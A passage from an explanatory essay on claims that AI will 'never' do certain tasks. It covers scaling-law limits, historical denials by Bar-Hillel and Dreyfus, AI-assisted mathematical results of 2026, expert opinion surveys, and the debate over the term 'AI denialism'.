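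In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the curve, which bends sharply in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Under the 2022 formula, steady growth in data and model size would have slowed the fall.

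The bend may have a less dramatic explanation than a breakthrough. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of short posts on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, using the research and spare computing power it had accumulated. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Capability indexes also show no matching bend. METR researchers suggest that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of thought, which raises benchmark scores without changing the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on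 that suggestion, gives METR's estimate of the acceleration as fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

Catching up probably explains much of this, but the episode still shows that training on text had not reached a limit during the flat years. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The scores of finished models kept rising in the meantime because of reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought.

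### When a shortage amounts to "never"

Some requirements are so large that nobody could ever meet them, and a capacity limit then has the same practical consequence as a denial.

Under the 2022 formula, reducing the data term to 0.001 would take (410.7/0.001)^(1/0.28) tokens, or about 10²⁰, which is more than 300,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of all useful public text. Roughly 117 billion people have ever lived. If each had spoken 16,000 words a day for fifty years, a complete record of their speech would come to about 3 × 10¹⁹ words, which is still too few. The refitted constants lower the requirement to about 2 × 10¹⁷ tokens, still some 600 times the estimated supply. Nobody has identified a task that requires prediction this close to the floor, but if one did, and more human text were the only way to get there, saying that a model needs more data would amount to saying that it could never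 do the task.

For a particular task, the exponent of the error curve matters most. Suppose a model names the wrong father in 20 per cent of novels and careful readers do so in 2 per cent. The model's error rate has to fall to a tenth. If the error rate is proportional to 1/Dᵇ, the data must grow by a factor of 10^(1/b):

| Exponent b | Growth in data that halves the errors | Growth in data that cuts them to a tenth |
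|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.28 | 12 times | 3,700 times |
| 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

At an exponent of 0.28, a model that had learned from a million novels would need 3,700 times as many, or 3.7 billion. Google counted about 130 million books of every kind in 2010, so more novels cannot be the remedy even at this ordinary exponent, though a better algorithm could still reduce the need for data. If that need halved every eight months, as the need for compute did until 2023, cutting it by a factor of 3,700 would take about eight years. Cutting it by a factor of 10²⁰ would take 44 years of uninterrupted halving, which is much closer to "never" in practice.

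Physics makes the limit on compute easier to calculate. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.1 × 10²⁰ joules. An H100 running at full speed uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, so a year of the world's electricity could power about 1.6 × 10³² operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. A task that needed 10³⁴ operations would be out of reach with today's chips but perhaps not with better ones. Thermodynamics sets a firmer limit, because erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A year of the world's electricity is therefore enough to erase at most about 4 × 10⁴⁰ bits. A task proven to need 10⁵⁰ erasures on any conventional computer would be beyond anyone's reach.

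To show that a shortage is permanent, a critic needs an error curve for the task itself, measured over a wide range of the resource, along with the human error rate and an upper limit on supply. The critic also needs a reason to think that a different training method would not change the curve, and this is the hardest part to provide. OpenAI's loss reached 0.76 in 2026, down from GPT-4's 0.91. At the rate it was falling before 2026, that drop would have taken nearly seven years, until about 2030.

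## What became of earlier denials

People have claimed for more than seventy years that computers will never do certain things, so some of these claims can now be compared with what happened. Optimists point to tasks that critics once declared impossible, and critics point to promises that researchers didn't keep. Learning from an old denial requires knowing what its author wrote, which approach it was about and why the author believed it. The reason matters as much as the outcome, because a denial can be false even though the difficulty behind it was real.

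### "The box was in the pen"

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s and came to think its main goal was an illusion. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his argument on a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator usually has to choose between two different words. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose correctly.

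Readers choose the right meaning of "pen" because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not a writing pen. When colleagues suggested giving the computer this knowledge, Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The facts people know are in a sense infinite, because someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People work these facts out when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way for a machine to do the same.

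The word "imaginable" makes this a denial about every possible program. Elsewhere in the paper, Bar-Hillel wrote more cautiously that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not come "in the foreseeable future". He recommended that people correct the output of partly automatic systems.

Even people find the sentence hard if they don't know the story. In *Human Translateability Test*, Ellis (1959) read it aloud to eight people, along with "The inkstand was in the pen". Some said it made no sense, and one asked whether "pen" was short for "penitentiary". Masterman (1959) replied to Bar-Hillel that a more modest goal, "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation, was feasible. Oettinger (1963) largely agreed with Bar-Hillel and blamed "over-zealous propagandists" for the high hopes.

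Current language models interpret the story correctly. As a model's layers combine information from nearby words, "toy", "box" and "in" move the numbers that represent "pen" towards the meaning "enclosure". Nobody entered the sizes of boxes and pens, but a network that has learned what fits into what is better at predicting stories about children and toys.

Translating this story correctly proves little, because the example is famous and is probably in the training data. The word "toy" might also be enough of a clue. Bar-Hillel's paper contains a better test, the sentences "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". They contain the same words, so a program that relies on which words occur together will translate "pen" the same way both times.

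The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of questions in which changing a word or phrase changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it mean the suitcase. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues report that transformer-based systems had passed 90 per cent accuracy by 2019. The paper does not conclude that the systems have common sense in general.

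Bar-Hillel's denial was therefore false, although he was right that translation needs knowledge of the world. His mistake was to assume that people would have to supply that knowledge as a list of facts and a scheme for drawing inferences from them. Language models, which succeeded, descend from statistical methods that he knew about but thought people overrated. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the longer paper to which his argument was an appendix, has a section against "the Overestimation of Statistics". His forecast did much better than his denial, since nothing close to fully automatic translation of high quality existed for more than fifty years after he wrote.

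Bar-Hillel had made another claim six years earlier. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up hope of a machine ever producing an acceptable translation of a real work of literature, because nobody could build the necessary cultural and artistic abilities into it. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Bar-Hillel (1954) listed imagination and knowledge of the author's life and background among the requirements for translating a novel. His claim about literature is harder to check, since readers disagree about which translations of novels are acceptable, even human ones.

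### What Dreyfus wrote about chess

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Hubert Dreyfus attacked such predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He wrote that "still" no program could play even amateur chess, which was a comment on the programs of the time. One of them had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. People have often misquoted him as saying that no computer would ever play even amateur chess.

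Dreyfus gave a reason for doubting the approach. Chess programs searched through possible moves, replies to those moves, and replies to the replies. The number of possibilities multiplies at every step, so no program can examine them all. He thought good human players avoid the problem by "zeroing in" on the promising part of the board without first going through the alternatives.

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Mac Hack also searched, but it used rules of thumb to choose which moves to examine. The game didn't contradict what Dreyfus had written about the programs of 1965, but it showed that search could beat an amateur sooner than a reader of his paper might have expected.

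Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could examine about 200 million positions a second. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so looking six moves ahead for each side gives 35¹² lines of play, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸. Examining them all at that speed would take more than 500 years. But once a program has found one reply that ruins a move, it can skip the other replies. If it happens to try the best moves first, this shortcut cuts the number of lines to about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, which Deep Blue could examine in about 18 seconds.

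The exponential growth that worried Dreyfus was real, but the shortcut halved the exponent and the hardware was fast enough to handle the rest. Search succeeded at chess, which counts against his doubts about that approach, though he may still have been right about how people play. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer that chooses moves without looking ahead and plays fast online games at grandmaster level. It learned from a search program's judgements of positions, so search still contributed.

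### The claim that machines produce nothing new

Chess came up again in September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster wrote, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote his statement in *After Math*, where they compare mathematicians' situation with that of chess and Go players and ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics too.

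The mathematics of 2026 is also relevant to the stronger form of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never do anything really new. This claim covers all digital computers, and the usual reason for it is that a computer only carries out instructions. The claim was already doubtful in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s. But EQP did little except apply rules to equations, and few people regarded the conjecture as one of the great problems.

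In May 2026 a language model at OpenAI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square give four such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, and the model found arrangements with more pairs than this would allow. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

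The Jacobian conjecture was next, in July. It was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century, along with the limits of intelligence. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains the conjecture in terms of moving points around in space. The conjecture was that if a rule made of polynomials never folds or crushes the space around any point, another polynomial rule can always put every point back. Calculating a quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether the first rule meets that condition. Well-known mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, had published proofs that turned out to contain errors.

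Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable:

> F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map is one-to-one near every point. But it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by substitution. It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both points.

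Finding the formula was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that for polynomials of this degree the determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which had to be zero. F consists of three polynomials, each with only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone could have found such a map by brute force. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the result with the proof assistant Isabelle and extended it to every higher dimension. According to Alpöge's announcement, Akhil Mathew had prompted the question. The two-dimensional case is still open.

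### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the year's results is about prime numbers. The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to other values of s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has a real part of one half. This hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of their number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

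In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not settle it, but proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros are where Riemann expected them to be, up from the previous bound of 41.6 per cent.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalization of it. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The community that maintains Lean confirmed it the next day. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that two independent tools showed that the theorem in the code matches the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

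Alpöge contributed a great deal. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes his account, in which he began in a simpler setting and steered the search towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The work took months of repeated attempts. By contrast, most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October took a single prompt, according to reporting that Torres summarizes.

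The language models among these systems learn from text and then from reinforcement learning, which can reward them for proofs that a computer accepts. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, a language model writes short programs that construct mathematical objects, an automatic test scores the objects, and the best programs go back to the model for improvement. People choose the problem and write the test. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who used the system with colleagues, told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that it did better with encouragement such as "You can do this", for reasons nobody knows.

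Machines have produced something new, if "new" means true, previously unknown and hard for experts to find. A sceptic could say that Alpöge, not Claude, originated the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That is a fair question about one proof, but it doesn't explain the results that needed only a single prompt. Sceptics may also object that the models only recombine existing mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio has remarked that the Riemann proof uses most of the number theory of the past fifty years. But human mathematicians build on earlier work too, and nobody had produced these results before.

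A more demanding claim, about whether AI can produce new mathematical ideas, remains open. In March, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains such an idea. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers grew to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

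Some AI proofs are less opaque. Experts have worked out the argument of an earlier one, which Quanta Magazine covered in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) compared three results that Alpöge and his collaborators announced on 20 November. He judged the Riemann proof the least understood and a proof about the Euler equations, which also describe fluid flow, the best understood.

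### Denials that have held for their own approach

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, which tried to build Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia by writing down everyday knowledge as statements in logic, such as that people stop buying things once they are dead. Over nearly four decades its staff entered tens of millions of statements. Companies found some uses for the system, but it never understood ordinary stories or conversations as well as a child does. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had both argued that hand-written rules would not be enough for common sense, and so far they have been right about this approach. The success of language models doesn't contradict them, because nobody entered those models' knowledge by hand.

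The record is still weaker evidence than the proof that exists for single-layer perceptrons. Cyc might have needed ten times as many statements, or better inference methods. Most researchers gave up on the approach long ago, and nobody can show that an abandoned approach would have kept failing. Language models can write rules far faster than Lenat's staff could, so someone could now repeat the experiment on a much larger scale.

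A more recent denial concerned a single method. After Claude's partial result in August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported the mathematician James Maynard's opinion that there was "no pathway" from the techniques behind that result to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis was proved three months later. Tao's first impression was that the new proof relies on the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and other fields, and on arithmetic geometry. If the August techniques play no essential part in the proof, Maynard's statement is still correct, because it was about those techniques and not about every way AI might succeed.

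### Promises that failed

Researchers who expected success also have a poor forecasting record. The first three forecasts in this table come from Simon and Newell's 1958 article *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will prove an important new theorem | 1968 | Arguably in 1996, certainly by 2026 |
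| A computer will write music that critics consider valuable | 1968 | No agreed date, because critics disagree |
| Machines will be able to do any work a person can do (Simon, 1965) | 1985 | Not true by late 2026 |
| The problem of creating AI will be largely solved (Minsky, 1967) | "Within a generation", or roughly 2000 | Not true by 2000 |

Every date was too early, by 29 years in the case of chess. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who saw a pattern in which the pioneers of each new method make optimistic predictions, and disappointment and reassessment follow. He wrote in 2010 that many of these predictions had not been obviously unreasonable, so their failure should make people more cautious about the next one.

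The two forecasts that came true also did so in a way Simon and Newell had not expected. They hoped to succeed with programs that imitated human reasoning, but Deep Blue relied on speed, and the theorems of 2026 came from neural networks. If success by a different approach doesn't refute critics of the original approach, it doesn't vindicate the optimists who backed the original approach.

Forecasters have also been too pessimistic. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given only a 10 per cent chance that another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026. One surprise doesn't show that a 10 per cent forecast was unreasonable, since events given that chance should happen one time in ten, but it is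 a reminder that predicted dates can be too late as well as too early.

### A gap that remains at work

Proofs are unusual in that a computer can check them completely. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and Epoch's staff graded the answers by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two of the Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

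On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that asking them to check their own work would not be enough. Epoch's results, at least for research work, fit fairly well with the world Williams imagines, in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

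The results come from one organization's small sample of tasks and cover only models that existed in November 2026. Still, if someone had claimed in 2020 that language models would never do such research to a professional standard, the results show that the claim would not yet have been refuted. It would not have been proved either, because the models might improve with better training on work that is slow to judge.

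### Why the record misleads

A claim that machines will never do something is refuted if a machine does it, but waiting can't confirm the claim because it has no deadline. Suppose critics in 1960 listed 100 things machines would never do and were right about 60 of them, and machines have since done 25 of the other 40. A historian who counts only settled cases will find 25 refuted denials and none confirmed. The critics will seem to have been wrong every time, although most of their claims were true.

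An optimist's forecast that names a date fails once the date has passed, even if the machine arrives a year later. The prediction that a computer would be chess champion by 1968 counts as a failure, but it would have counted as a success if it had said "some day". The track records of optimists and deniers therefore depend more on who named dates than on who understood the technology.

People also remember a denial better once a machine has refuted it, because the refutation makes a good story. Retelling may exaggerate the denial, since the 1967 chess game is a better story if Dreyfus had said "never". Denials that still stand, such as those about hand-written rules, rarely make the news. Successes are also better known than failures, because companies seldom announce the problems that their models couldn't solve.

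Studies that report every attempt are therefore more informative than collections of successes. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Mathematicians chose the problems, so these figures may not apply to mathematics in general.

AI Impacts compiled its list of arguments in 2019, a year before GPT-3, so the list records denials made before the outcomes were known. Under "lack of progress" it gives two examples of tasks that researchers had specified decades earlier and still not solved: answering open-ended questions and manipulating things effectively with a robot arm. Language models now answer open-ended questions on almost any subject. Progress with the robot arm is harder to judge because nobody had said how well it would have to work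 to count as effective.

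## Surveys of opinion and the dispute over the word "denialism"

In 2006, the AI@50 conference marked fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop where AI research got its name. Participants voted on when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who answered, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) published the counts, which came from the organizers.

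At a meeting that every living participant of the 1956 workshop attended, 41 per cent of voters said "never". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* relays the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. The phrase "every other aspect" encourages that reading, since a person could expect machines to match people at every task and still doubt that they would simulate every aspect of a mind.

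### How the wording changes the number of "nevers"

The share of people who say "never" depends heavily on the question. Voters at AI@50 also estimated when people would understand the brain well enough to build a simulation of human thought, and far fewer of them said "never". In a survey run in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents for the years by which such machines would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing.

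| Question | Share answering "never" |
|---|---|
| Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence (2006) | 41% (50 of 123) |
| People understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought (2006) | 21% (19 of 89) |
| People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought (2006) | 14% (15 of 110) |
| 90% chance of machines that can do most professions (2012–13) | 16.5% (28 of 170) |
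| 50% chance of such machines (2012–13) | 4.1% (7 of 170) |
| 10% chance of such machines (2012–13) | 1.2% (2 of 170) |

The 28 people who answered "never" for a 90 per cent chance that such machines would exist were saying only that the chance would never get that high. Someone who considers the machines impossible would also have to answer "never" for a 10 per cent chance, and two people did.

In the same survey, about 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" when asked which research approaches would help most. Since only two people ruled out a 10 per cent chance, most of the 30 must have meant something milder than that or skipped the later question. A third of the answers included methods "currently completely unknown", which suggests doubt about existing approaches but not about machines in general.

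Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take their survey, and 31 per cent responded. One group came from a philosophy conference where Hubert Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker and participants were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Even so, this group's median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2048, close to the 2050 given by a group of the most cited AI researchers. The survey left "never" answers out of its averages, a common practice that makes a field look slightly more optimistic than it is.

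Some polls have no separate option for people who think human-level machines are impossible. In a poll of 67 computer scientists that Donald Michie reported in 1973, the last category was "more than 50 years", so these people had to choose the same answer as those who expected such machines in 2030.

### Why experts disagreed about deep learning

None of these questions named an approach. In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Her interview guide included the question "What do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?" The experts came from computer science, including machine learning, and from neuroscience, psychology, philosophy and mathematics.

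Together the respondents named 40 limitations, but they rarely took a definite position on whether deep learning could reach human level. They mostly differed in how probable they thought it was. One of the more optimistic said that existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute", which is a claim about limited capacity, because it makes success depend on a very large amount of compute. The pessimists thought that important insights were missing and that scaling was infeasible or too inefficient to supply them, so they doubted both the resources and the method.

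Cremer traced the disagreement to five open questions about abstraction, generalization, explanatory models, planning, and whether a system must learn by acting in a real environment. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) later treated them as research questions, such as whether networks' ability to generalize should "inspire optimism about deep learning". Experts could agree on how well a network did on new examples and still disagree about what this implied for harder tasks.

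Cremer chose the interviewees for variety, so the study can't show how common any view was. It also predates GPT-3. Some pessimists said deep learning lacked the insight needed for grammar, among other things, but language models now routinely write grammatical prose.

### What 76 per cent of respondents doubted

The most quoted recent figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part. About a fifth were students, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research.

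Participants chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, for instance, and 31 per cent answered those on AI with a physical body. The 76 per cent is therefore probably a share of the people who chose the AGI questions, and there may be well under 475 of them. The survey also predates most of the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

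People with very different opinions could have ticked "unlikely", which is also a weaker claim than "never". One might believe that no neural network will ever reason as people do, which is a capability denial. Another might think that scaling would work but that the world will run out of text or money first. A third might expect success as soon as someone adds lasting memory to a language model. All three agree that scaling alone won't be enough, so the answer doesn't show which view a respondent holds.

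Journalists turned the result into three different claims, all of which a researcher could reject while accepting the original statement. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* drops the reference to scaling and narrows "current AI approaches" to language models. TechSpot describes scaling as adding computing power and data, which makes the result sound like a finding about two resources. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports that the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way.

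The survey also asked what minimum percentage of a system's techniques would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, for it to reason at a human level. About 62 per cent of respondents said at least half. This is a claim about a missing component, which more compute or data might not supply, but there is no agreed way to measure what percentage of a system is symbolic. For example, a language model that writes a proof for a logic program to check could count as mostly neural or as half symbolic.

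Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, favours such a combination. Interviewed by Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, an article published by IBM, Rossi said that models need to "truly understand, not just predict", and described a language model that proposes answers while a symbolic component checks their logic. This position is mixed, because it denies that larger neural networks are enough by themselves but treats the gap as something engineers can close. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI likewise finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building robots that match people.

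### Surveys published in 2026

Recent surveys ask mainly about dates, risks and policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the same survey asked about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the median was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to explain except by the wording. The review warns that the framing of a question can change the answer substantially and that such surveys may attract optimists.

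The review also gives the results of a 2025 question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter at only 30 per cent. AI solved one in 2026. A forecast of 30 per cent isn't a denial, and one outcome can't show that it was unreasonable, but the more pessimistic experts had thought this unlikely even by a date fourteen years after it happened.

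The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, from 2026, is largely about governance. Respondents worried about disruption to jobs, the weakening of democracy, and AI companies gaining power over the governments that should oversee them. People who consider AI incapable would have less reason to worry about some of these outcomes, but the answers are weak evidence of which abilities the experts expect AI to have.

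An October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), found mixed opinions about AI's risks and benefits. Opinions about AI's benefits differ from opinions about its ability, since a person may think a chatbot writes excellent essays and still wish that it didn't.

A survey could separate the claims by naming one task and one approach, then asking three questions. Will a system built this way ever do the task as well as people? If it can't now, which resource would close the gap? If none would, could engineers add something to the system that would? The second question would identify capacity limits, and the third would distinguish people who want a hybrid from people who want to start again.

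### LeCun, Sutton and Marcus

Three prominent critics of language models often appear together in these debates, though their claims differ. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he told AFP in early 2025 that people would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). Taken alone, this statement resembles the one most AAAI respondents endorsed, because the word "just" denies that scale is sufficient but leaves open what else might be added.

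LeCun's argument that errors accumulate with every token was a capability denial. He later left Meta to found a company that develops world models, and in a January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times* he called language models basically a dead end for superintelligence. Superintelligence means exceeding people, so someone could agree that this approach won't reach it and still expect language models to equal people at many tasks. LeCun expects machines to reach human level by other means.

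Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people say and have no goal in the world by which to judge their actions. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models. His objection is mainly to the training method. He is not sceptical about compute, since he argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit growing compute win in the long run.

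When Patel asked why engineers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience, Sutton agreed that nothing in principle prevents it. He objected that building on human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers become attached to it. His claim about starting with language models is therefore a forecast based on the field's history, while his criticism of pure imitation comes closer to a denial.

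Gary Marcus has long said that neural networks are not enough by themselves. *Deep Learning* (2018), his critique of the technique, complains that it needs too much data and repeats his earlier opinion that it is "only part of the larger challenge" of building intelligent machines. It also repeats his remark that such techniques were "still a long way" from integrating abstract knowledge, which is a claim about what they could not do yet. In June 2025, responding to Apple's puzzle experiments, he wrote that language models were no direct route to a transformative AGI. He added that this did not mean the end of neural networks, and that other kinds, especially ones that work better with symbols, might eventually succeed.

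Marcus therefore comes close to denying that pure language models can reach human level, but he is optimistic about hybrids. His position is harder to test than in 2018 because many products now combine a language model with other programs. None of the three men denies that machines can match people, although readers of headlines could easily think they do.

### How critics of AI came to be called denialists

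GPT-4 wrote the 2023 LessWrong post on "capabilities denial" after a user asked it to present the idea as a form of science denial and to include experts on AI bias among the deniers. The post compared capabilities denial with denying climate change, and recommended exposing deniers' techniques and emphasizing the consensus among experts. The comparison works poorly for claims about the future of an approach, because AI researchers don't agree on what language models will eventually do in the way climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. Most of the researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would be enough.

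Another LessWrong post, from 2025, predicted that the public might come to deny even abilities that AI had demonstrated. Its author reasoned that people who dislike something tend to believe it is bad in every way, so dislike of AI could turn into disbelief in its abilities. The main example was a set of Reddit threads where people dismissed real footage of humanoid robots as computer-generated. The author called this "pretty weak evidence" and had found no polls on the subject. The example is also odd, because people who say that an AI made a convincing video are crediting it with a considerable ability.

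The word reached a wider audience late in 2025 through Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs Unanimous AI. In *The rise of AI denialism* (2025), he attributed talk of stalled progress, worthless output and a financial bubble to denial, "the first stage of grief", over the prospect of losing cognitive supremacy to machines. Most of these opinions concern how fast AI is progressing or what companies are worth. A person who expects AI shares to crash may also expect AI to match people eventually, just as investors in 2000 could be right about the internet and still lose money on internet companies.

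Rosenberg's companion essay in VentureBeat, *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, uses the term in the sense closest to capability denial as defined here. It describes denialists as insisting that certain human qualities, especially creativity and emotional intelligence, "will always be out of reach of AI systems". Rosenberg replies that requiring inner motivation for true creativity is circular, because it defines creativity by how people experience it and ignores the quality of the work. He names nobody who holds the view, so readers can't check whether the people he has in mind said "always".

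Mounk describes three kinds of AI denialism, all of which differ from capability denial. He takes his first example from an essay in *The New Yorker* by Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and said she had never used ChatGPT. Mounk can fairly object to judging a system's competence without trying it. But disgust at a technology is a value judgement, and Tolentino's complaint that people who use ChatGPT more become lonelier could be true however capable the chatbot is.

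### Objections to the word

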